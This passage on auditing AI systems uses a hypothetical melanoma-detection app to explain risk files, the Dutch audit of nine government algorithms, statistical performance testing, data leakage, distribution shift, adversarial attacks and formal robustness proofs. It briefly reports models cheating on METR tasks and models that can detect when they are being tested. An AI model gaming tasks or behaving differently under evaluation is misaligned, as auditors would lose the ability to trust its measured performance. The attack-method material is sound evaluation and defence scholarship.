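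The standard ranks a safer design first among the ways to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures and then warnings. Here the maker could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The patient whose photograph scored 0.31 would then have received the answer "malignant". If this change cuts the share of missed melanomas from 5% to 3%, the residual risk (the risk that remains after the measure) falls to 30 people per million, which is within the limit. The maker also has to assess any new risks the measure creates. If the share of false alarms among harmless lesions rises from 10% to 20%, almost 100,000 more people per million photographed will get a false alarm.

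After release, the maker has to collect information from use and revise its estimates. A false "benign" is easy to overlook, because patients who receive one have no reason to complain until they fall ill, and may not connect the illness with the app. The maker would learn more by contacting a random sample of patients a year after they were told "benign", and an auditor can check whether it does this.

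### A sound procedure with an unsupported number

An auditor could check this whole file and find nothing wrong. The maker set the limit before making the estimate, the multiplication is correct, a dermatologist signed the severity rating, and the threshold in the released code is 0.3. But the conclusion depends on the 3% miss rate, which comes from a test report. If the test photographs were taken in clinics with good cameras, and the app misses 10% of melanomas in photographs taken under a bedroom lamp, the app will harm 100 people per million, more than twice the limit.

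Tests of performance and robustness are needed to check whether the 3% holds in use. The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate, because someone who finds a way to make melanomas pass as benign can use it once or a thousand times, and no one can predict which from past records.

Tracing a figure back to its evidence is ordinary audit work, so the auditor can ask where the 3% came from and reject it if the test photographs don't resemble those that patients take. The auditor can find that a number lacks support this way, but can't supply the right one. When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 requires the maker to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. For photographs taken in poor light, the maker would have to assume that a missed melanoma may kill and look for a stronger measure, such as having a doctor review every "benign" answer. That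 would cost far more than writing down 3%, so the maker has a reason to prefer the number.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Public auditors have tried this kind of examination on systems in daily use. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), which covers algorithms at nine public organisations. The full Dutch version, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), sets out the criteria and the method.

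The criteria cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles are part of all four. Many of the questions would apply to the lesion app. An auditor could ask whether the developers recorded the reasons for their design choices, justified the training settings, and kept training, validation and test data apart. The auditor could also ask whether the organisation keeps logs and withdraws access rights when an employee leaves.

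The organisations had to explain and document how they limited each risk. At least two auditors then rated every measure as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective measure meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. One high risk on an important element was enough for a negative verdict. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. The method did not include running the algorithms on test cases.

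| Organisation | Task of the algorithm | Type | Met the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Yes |
| Fine collection agency | Matches number plates with addresses | Data exchange | Yes |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Signals possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Yes |
| Benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Decision tree | No, mainly IT management |
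| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension claims | Decision tree | No, mainly IT management |
| Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of claims for COVID-19 support | Risk classification | No, mainly IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | No, several areas |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | No, several areas |
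| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Learning algorithm | No, several areas |

The Court classed only the police system as a learning algorithm. The passport checker may also have been a trained model, but neither the office using it nor the Court could see its variables. Public auditors are already familiar with rule-based systems, as the UK's National Audit Office explains in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. All three algorithms that passed were rule-based, so the audit has no example of a learned model that met the criteria. The Court also chose systems where it expected problems, so the six failures are weak evidence about government algorithms in general.

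Most of the failings were unrelated to machine learning. All six organisations that failed were unable to show that only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm. The Court had found the same weakness in ordinary government IT for years.

The passport checker is the case most similar to the lesion app. The identity data office had outsourced it under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still did its job or whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often. The auditors discovered these problems with classical methods.

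The auditors could establish less about the police system, which was trained on historical crime data. If the police had watched some districts more closely in the past, the data would contain more recorded crime from those districts, and the predictions would repeat the pattern. The auditors found that the police had not checked for this, but had no measurement of whether the predictions were biased.

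Later audits have been broader but less detailed. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. For more than half of these systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. In the State Comptroller of Israel's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 national audit offices used more than 92 questions to compare how ready their governments were for AI. Their findings cover strategy, funding, skills and controls, not the behaviour of particular models.

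### Do such audits reward paperwork?

The audited organisations could object that the Court had marked them down for poor records rather than poor algorithms. The government made this objection to parliament on behalf of the police in October 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective. The government said the police had taken most of the other measures, such as periodic reviews, but had not recorded them well enough for the Court. If so, the audit could rate a careless organisation with good records above a careful one with poor records.

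If a review isn't recorded, neither an outsider nor colleagues who take over the system can tell whether it happened, and those colleagues have no earlier result to compare with their own. At the identity data office, the missing agreements left it unclear what the software did. Missing records are therefore good evidence of a problem, even if the algorithm works.

Complete records are much weaker evidence that an algorithm works. The Benefits Intelligence Agency met the criteria with a system that compares government databases and alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong. Five months later, the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on these alerts or whether the alerts were correct. The Court's framework includes questions about performance measures, but the 12 elements in the Court's summary of its findings, such as risk assessment,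 monitoring, bias and access control, do not include an error rate.

The driver testing office went further than the criteria required. According to the same government answers, it regularly checks a sample of its algorithm's decisions and had found no flaws. Auditors could make such a check a condition for passing. For the lesion app, this would mean comparing a sample of its answers with biopsy results and counting the melanomas it missed.

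## What can a performance test prove?

An auditor can count the melanomas that the lesion app misses without understanding the network. The auditor needs the app and a set of photographs with known diagnoses, and could test a decision tree or a doctor in the same way. Even so, Berghoff and colleagues classed performance as only partly auditable. The count describes the photographs in the test, but patients will use the app on new ones. An auditor can draw conclusions about those only if the test photographs are a random sample of the kind that patients will take.

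*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that testing can only refute claims about how an AI system behaves, because it can reveal defects but can't prove that there are none. This is true of a claim such as "the app never misses a melanoma", which no number of correct answers can prove. But a test can support a claim about a rate, such as "the app misses fewer than 4% of melanomas", with a known chance of error.

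### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares it with a legal procedure. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and abandons it only when the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption has the burden of proof. The auditor decides in advance what counts as very unlikely, often a probability below 5%.

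The test needs a measure and a limit. For the lesion app, the measure is the share of melanomas that the app calls benign, and the limit follows from the maker's risk file. Dividing the accepted risk of 40 people per million by the file's figures for how common melanomas are and how often a miss causes serious harm gives a highest acceptable miss rate of

m = 0.00004 / (0.005 × 0.2) = 0.04

or 4%. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, recommend deriving limits in this way. They point out that classical risk management usually treats the likelihood of a failure as given, whereas the developer of a trained network should set it as a target and test the network against it.

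Suppose the app misses 4 of 40 melanomas, or 10%. If the law presumed the app acceptable, the auditor would have to prove that its miss rate exceeds 4%. An app with a miss rate of exactly 4% would miss 4 or more of 40 in about 7% of such tests, so the auditor couldn't prove that the rate is higher. If the law presumed the app unacceptable, the maker would have to prove a miss rate below 4% and would clearly fail. The second presumption is safer for patients, and it gives the maker a reason to collect more photographs.

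The inspection company TÜV Austria uses the second presumption in its audits. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by the company and its research partners, gives the example of a system that must be right in more than 90% of cases and is right in 94% of the test cases. With 100 test cases, a system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the tested system fails. With 200, the chance is 3.2%, so it passes.

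The parties also have to agree on the measure before they see the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in each group. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

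### What 50 misses in 1,000 show

Suppose the maker tests the app on 1,000 photographs of melanomas, with the threshold at 0.5, and it misses 50. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but another sample would have given a slightly different count. If the true rate is p and the photographs are independent, the number of misses X in n photographs follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

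An auditor can use this formula to find the range of true rates that fit the result. The lower limit, about 3.7%, is the rate at which 2.5% of tests would produce 50 or more misses. The upper limit, about 6.5%, is the rate at which 2.5% of tests would produce 50 or fewer. Together, these limits form the exact 95% confidence interval. If auditors repeated the procedure with many random samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

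In the risk file, the maker lowered the threshold to 0.3 and cut the miss rate to 3%, which is within the 4% limit. But if the 3% comes from 30 misses in 1,000, an app with a true miss rate of 4% would do at least as well in about 6% of tests, so the maker has narrowly failed to prove that its app meets the limit. With 60 misses in 2,000, the estimate is still 3%, but the chance falls to about 1% and the app passes, so the risk calculation needed the larger test.

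Small groups of patients are harder to assess. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 melanomas were on dark skin, and the app with the original threshold missed 6 of them. Its miss rate is then 15%, with an interval from about 6% to 30%. The auditor can conclude that the app exceeds the 4% limit for these patients, but not by how much. Even a perfect result on 40 melanomas would not have proved that the app was good enough, since an app with a 4% miss rate would miss none of them in 20% of tests (0.96⁴⁰). To prove that, the maker would need to test the app on at least 74 melanomas on dark skin, and the app would have to recognise them all.

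Melanomas are also rare, so a random sample of patients' photographs would have to include about 200,000 to contain 1,000 melanomas. The maker can instead sample melanomas and harmless lesions separately, provided it also reports their error rates separately. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because an app that called every lesion benign would be right for 99.5% of photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues list reliance on accuracy alone among the mistakes they have found in audits.

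The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 1,000 photographs show only 200 patients, five each, the app may make the same mistake on all five photographs of a patient. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same patient, the sample gives as much information as about 333 independent photographs (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

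### Tests without a single failure

When a failure could kill many people, the developer hopes to see none in the test. The auditor can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

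p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. For the lesion app's miss rate, this means recognising 30,000 melanomas in a row, which would require a random sample of about 6 million patients' photographs. A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 melanomas.

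A system that meets the requirement can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

Some aircraft functions must fail less than once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same formula, the developer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, more than 340,000 years for a single system. At NASA, Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter and means an average of 10 billion hours before a failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure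 rate.

They also examined two ways to shorten the test. The first is to extrapolate from the bugs that developers find and repair. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

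The second way is to run the tests faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, would require only 16 days of testing. This could shorten testing of the lesion app, since a patient might use it once a month and a computer can classify thousands of photographs an hour. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. Faster computers don't speed up that step, because every melanoma in the test must have been confirmed by a biopsy.

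Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would need hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

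This conclusion assumes that accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), part of a mailing-list discussion, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of the calculation under that condition. The conclusion also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, so a developer who updates the driving software every month can't simply add together the miles driven by all versions.

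Whether testing is practical therefore depends on the failure rate that a use requires. A test can feasibly demonstrate a 4% miss rate for melanomas, but not a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

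### TÜV Austria's functional trustworthiness

All these calculations need a random sample, and someone has to define the population it is drawn from. TÜV Austria's method, functional trustworthiness, combines a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

No formula can describe every photograph that a patient might take. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore ask for a written procedure, which they call a stochastic application domain definition. It first describes how inputs arise in use, which for the lesion app might be adults in the EU photographing a mole at home. It then states the technical conditions, such as the camera's resolution and the lighting. Finally, it explains how to draw a sample, for example by choosing users at random and arranging for a dermatologist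 to examine each one. A third party should be able to follow the procedure and repeat the test.

How testers choose their sample changes what a result means. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, 80% accuracy could mean that the system gets every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the testers choose equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means that the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right. The lesion app's maker faces the same choice with light and dark skin, and should set a separate limit for each.

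Readers may still interpret a written definition differently, for example by disagreeing about whether it includes a mole under a tattoo. Schweighofer and colleagues propose to settle such cases by what an average informed user would understand, which they compare to the "average consumer" in product liability law. This is workable, but it means the statistics are based on a judgement about what the definition covers.

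Nessler and colleagues insist that testers draw the sample after training, so that no information about the sample can reach the network or its designers. They compare the procedure with randomised trials of medicines. In their view, calling a test set "sufficiently representative", as the draft AI Act did, means nothing unless the testers drew it at random from a defined population.

They also claimed that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its developers defined the domain and whether they tested the system statistically there. All three also signed the 2025 white paper, which calls it an illusion that performance tests alone can settle the risks and qualities of an AI system. The later position is more convincing, because an auditor can't tell from a score whether the sample was independent and has to examine how the developers collected and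 handled the data.

### The faults that auditors found

TÜV Austria's auditors have found many violations of these conditions. Schweighofer and colleagues describe some of them but don't report how often each occurred.

Several faults concern how well the data covered the intended domain. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they meant to sell it across Europe. Others used image filters to imitate difficult conditions instead of collecting pictures under them, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions. BSI's traffic-sign test has the same weakness because its rain is artificial. Some test sets were too small to support a confident conclusion.

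Another group of faults is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process and makes the network look better than it is. Developers have put frames from one video into both the training and test sets, and have adjusted or selected data using the whole dataset before separating out the test set. If the lesion app's maker scaled each photograph's brightness by the average across all the photographs, the test photographs would influence the training data.

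Leakage can also come from how the developers gathered the data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a hypothetical network for recognising birds by their calls, where the recordings of different species come from sources that use different audio formats. The network could score well by recognising the formats, without learning anything about birds. Similarly, if one clinic supplied all the melanomas and another all the harmless moles, the lesion network could learn to tell the clinics' cameras apart.

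In one published case, researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation. Many patients therefore appeared in both sets, so the network could recognise a patient instead of the disease. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the measured performance fell.

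Checking the patient numbers in the records would have revealed the problem, but a larger test would not have, because the extra images would have come from the same patients. Classical methods are useful here because they can show whether a performance figure means what the developer claims.

### A low error rate doesn't stop an attacker

If a phone that should recognise only its owner rejects all of 30,000 independent attempts by other people, testers can use the 3/n rule to state with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate, the share of such attempts that succeed, is below 1 in 10,000. This bound applies only to attempts like those tested, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks, as the biometrics speaker at the 2021 workshop warned.

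If a test finds that a face recognition system wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors, that rate applies to people like those in the test, who present their own faces. An attacker instead searches for an image that the system will accept. Once the attacker has found one, the system may accept it every time, even though the measured rate remains correct for ordinary impostors.

The talk also explained that the attacker could search unnoticed by building a copy of the system's network and using it to work out images that also fool the original. It recommended that biometric standards add tests against such attacks, along with checks that the system doesn't rely on irrelevant features such as the background. Likewise, the lesion app's 3% miss rate doesn't measure how the app handles photographs that someone has altered to make a melanoma pass as benign.

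### When the photographs change

Even without an attacker, the photographs in use can differ from those in the test. This is distribution shift. Schweighofer and colleagues report that standard image classifiers did worse on newer test pictures, although the researchers who collected them had followed the original procedure. They also give a mathematical limit on the damage:

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

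Here err_p(f) is the error rate of the network f on the test population p, and err_q(f) is its error rate on the population q of inputs it receives in use. The total variation distance d(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same group of inputs.

Suppose the maker tested the app on photographs from clinics, where it missed 5% of melanomas. At home, 20% of the photographs of melanomas are close-ups under a bedside lamp, which never occur in clinics, and the rest are like the clinics' photographs. The close-ups have a probability of 0 in clinics and 0.2 at home, so the distance is 0.2 and the miss rate at home is at most 25%. If the app missed every close-up, its miss rate at home would be close to that limit, at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

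The formula assumes that the correct answer for a given photograph stays the same, so it would no longer apply if pathologists changed their criteria for melanoma. In practice, nobody can measure the distance directly for images made of 150,528 numbers. TÜV Austria's approach is to compress each image into a short list of features with a neural network, then test whether the old and new images differ in any of them.

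Compression can hide a difference between two populations but can't create one. The distance between the compressed images may therefore be smaller than the true distance, which the formula requires. An alarm gives the maker good reason to check the app's performance, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove the miss rate has stayed the same.

The maker would learn more by following up patients who were told "benign", but it would need a great many. With a miss rate of 3% and false alarms for 20% of harmless lesions, about 1 in 5,300 "benign" answers is a missed melanoma. If the maker paid for 10,000 patients with "benign" answers to see a dermatologist, it would expect to find about two melanomas.

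Vadlamani and colleagues propose to treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a system has exceeded its limits. They acknowledge that the correct answers may arrive late or not at all. For the lesion app, monitoring would detect a large deterioration early but take years to detect a rise in the miss rate from 3% to 5%.

### Test sets wear out

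A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that authorities could certify systems with a fixed test set, because nobody could rule out that information from it had leaked into training. They accept fixed public benchmarks for their original purpose, comparing training methods.

Berghoff and colleagues describe a group at the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization that planned to test medical AI on undisclosed data. Developers can't train on a secret test set, but they can still learn from their scores on it. Suppose a maker submits 20 versions of its app, each with a true miss rate of 5%, for testing on the same 1,000 melanomas. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would have a measured miss rate of about 3.7% through luck alone. The lesion app's maker would have a similar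 problem if it chose the threshold of 0.3 by trying several on the test photographs.

Updates raise the same problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. If a maker tests ten versions that all fall just short of the requirement, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two procedures that keep the overall risk at 5%. In fixed sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 5% threshold, but after the first failure no later version can pass. The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance, so later versions can still pass after a failure. With five versions and equal shares, the first has to pass at a threshold of 1%. If it does, its share is added to the second's, which raises the second's threshold to 2%. If the second fails, the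 third is tested at 1%.

These procedures correct for lucky results, but not for information leaking from the test set into training. If a developer looks at the melanomas that version 1 missed and adds similar photographs to the training set, the test score may improve more than the app's accuracy on new photographs. The auditor then needs a new sample.

### Faulty tests

The reference answers can also be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 photographs labelled melanoma actually showed harmless moles, and the app correctly called them benign. The test would count those 20 answers as misses. The app's measured miss rate would be 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, although it had missed only 30 of the 980 real melanomas, or 3.1%. Adding more photographs with the same rate of labelling errors would make the 5% figure look more precise without correcting it.

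Developers of general-purpose models discovered such errors in SWE-bench Verified, one of their main benchmarks. It consists of 500 programming problems, with automatic tests that accept or reject each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found flawed tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. Because of how OpenAI selected the problems, this share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 problems are 16% of the 500, so a model could lose many points for correct work.

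The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. The two faults bias scores in opposite directions and may not cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

In another case, the result depended on how the testers counted cheating. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't support reliable estimates above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three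 is within the usable range. A confidence interval around any one of the estimates would not reflect how much the three differ.

### What remains measurable for general-purpose models

The lesion app has one task, but people use a general-purpose language model for almost anything. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the requests users might make. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers who plan lessons use the same models very differently from programmers, so an average over all tasks may describe neither group. Schweighofer and colleagues do not cover models without a specific intended use, which they leave to future work.

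An auditor can still measure how well such a model performs a defined task. Suppose the lesion app's maker adds a language model that explains each result to the patient, and requires that fewer than 2% of the explanations contradict the result. The maker fixes the model version and its instructions, draws 150 results at random from actual use, and asks doctors to check the explanations. If they find no contradictions, the 3/n rule puts the contradiction rate below 3/150, or 2%, with 95% confidence.

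This figure holds for one model version, one set of instructions and one group of patients. If the supplier changes the model version, the maker has to repeat the test. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same during a test as in use, which is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being tested.

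## Can robustness be verified?

A performance test shows how well the lesion app handles photographs like those in the sample. Robustness is how well the app works when photographs differ from these because of a yellow lamp, a shaking hand or an attacker who has changed the pixels. Auditors can search for changes that make the network fail (attacks), prove that no change within stated limits does so (formal verification), or obtain a similar guarantee with a small, known chance of error (statistical certificates).

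### Natural variation and deliberate attack

A tester can measure how often a network fails in rain or poor light, because these conditions vary independently of the network's weaknesses. An attacker searches for those weaknesses, so testing against attack means checking whether any harmful change to the input exists. Alagarswamy and colleagues covered both kinds of robustness with one requirement on worst-case error, which they rated "highly recommended" at all four risk levels. But their traffic-sign network did far worse under attack than in artificial rain, so a single error limit is unlikely to suit both.

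The best-known test of natural robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). They took a large collection of everyday photographs and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, they added up a network's error rates at the five levels and divided by the total for an older network, AlexNet:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

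They then averaged the result over the 15 corruptions. A score of 60% means the network's errors are on average 60% of AlexNet's, and this ratio can't be compared with a limit on an error rate, such as 4% missed melanomas. The average can also hide a failure on one corruption. An auditor of the lesion app would want the miss rate for motion blur on its own, because patients often hold the phone in one hand.

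Training a network to resist adversarial attacks doesn't necessarily make it robust to other changes in an image. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that this training made a network better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast.

### Pointwise robustness

For attacks, researchers use a precise definition. Let c(x) be the network's answer for a photograph x, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The network is pointwise robust at a photograph x₀, for a distance ε, if

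c(x) = c(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a distance, commonly the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 1/255, each of the lesion network's 150,528 input numbers can then rise or fall by one step or stay the same. That allows about 10 to the power 71,820 different images, and most people couldn't tell any of them from the original.

The definition doesn't require the diagnosis to be correct, so an app that called every lesion benign would be perfectly robust but useless. A useful network can't be robust everywhere, because its answer must change somewhere between a typical mole and a typical melanoma, and photographs close to that boundary won't be robust. Auditors therefore usually count the photographs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly.

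### How attacks find failures

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Close to a given photograph, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose each weight in that sum has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and an attacker moves every colour value by one step (about 0.0039) in the direction that lowers the sum. The total change is

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.59

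Networks like the app's usually compute a score s first and convert it into p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A melanoma with p = 0.62 has a score of 0.49. The attack lowers the score to −0.10 and p to 0.47, so the app labels the melanoma "benign".

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0039, or about 0.0015, which is almost 400 times smaller than if they all added up. A tester who tried random changes for years would probably conclude that the photograph was safe.

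To find the harmful direction, the attacker uses the same calculation that trains the network, but works out how the error L changes with each colour value instead of each weight. Projected gradient descent, the attack in the traffic-sign test, repeats the step

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∂L/∂x))

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has gone beyond the allowed distance back to the limit.

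A successful attack is excellent evidence that a network is not robust, because the auditor can run the network on the altered photograph and see the wrong answer. An unsuccessful attack shows only that one search failed, perhaps because the search was poor. Some defences make the gradient useless for finding failures without removing them, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had just appeared at a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Berghoff and colleagues (2021) concluded that no defence or combination of defences could reliably stop an attacker who adapts to it.

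### Training against attacks

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks every training photograph and trains the network on the altered version. The training program looks for weights w that keep the error low even for the worst change δ:

minimise over w: the average of max L(w, x + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If each attack takes ten steps, adversarial training requires roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. It also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Madry and colleagues (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%.

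RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On the same pictures with the same limit, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under attack in 2024, and Amini and colleagues reached 75.3% later that year. After six years, an attacker could still cause errors on about a quarter of these small pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer showed the original object clearly. The limit of 8/255 is therefore too large for some pictures, because changes within it can alter the correct answer.

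These percentages are upper limits, because a stronger attack can only lower them. A lower limit requires a proof. Suppose the lesion app classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, an attack succeeds on 300 of those, and a verifier proves that 400 of the other 650 are robust. The share that is both correct and robust is then between 40% and 65%, with 250 photographs undecided.

### A proof worked by hand

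A tiny network is enough to show how such a proof works. It has two inputs and two units, and the answer is "malignant" if y is positive:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.7

The original input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, gives y = 0.3. The question is whether y stays positive if each input changes by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ and the sum x₁ + x₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Both are positive, so h₁ and h₂ also lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and y lies between 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.7 = −0.1 and 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.7 = 0.7. This does not prove that y stays positive, because the range includes negative values.

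The range is too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. To make h₁ as small as possible, x₂ has to be 0.1. To make h₂ as small as possible, it has to be −0.1. It can't be both. A better method keeps the formulas for as long as it can. Since both units are active, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂, and x₂ disappears from the total:

y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1.7 = 2x₁ − 1.7

Now y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and none of them had to be tested.

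Both methods are examples of abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that calculates with sets of values. These sets contain every possible value and sometimes impossible ones too, so a successful proof of robustness is valid, but a failed proof does not show that the network lacks robustness.

### When the units can switch

The simplification worked because neither unit could output zero. If each input can change by 0.6, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and x₂ between −0.6 and 0.6. The sum inside each unit then ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so either unit may output zero. The answer is no longer robust, since x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0 gives y = −0.9, and one counterexample is enough to disprove robustness.

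Other properties of the same network still need a proof, for example that y never exceeds 1.55. Plain ranges allow y to reach 2.7. A better method encloses each unit between straight lines. For a sum z between −0.2 and 2.2, the output max(0, z) never lies above the line from 0 at z = −0.2 to 2.2 at z = 2.2:

h ≤ (2.2 / 2.4) · (z + 0.2)

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ again and gives y ≤ 1.6, which is close but not tight enough, so the verifier has to split the region into cases according to which units are active.

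| Active units | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ − 1.7 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ − x₂ − 1.7 | −0.9 to −0.5 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1.7 | −0.9 to −0.5 |
| Neither | −1.7 | Impossible, since x₁ would have to be zero or less |

In every case y is at most 1.5, which completes the proof. With n units that can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. A verifier can avoid most of them with branch and bound. It splits on one unit, calculates new limits for each branch, and splits again only where the limits are inconclusive. Here, if h₁ is inactive, the straight-line method shows that y is below −0.4, so the verifier does not need to split on h₂ in that branch.

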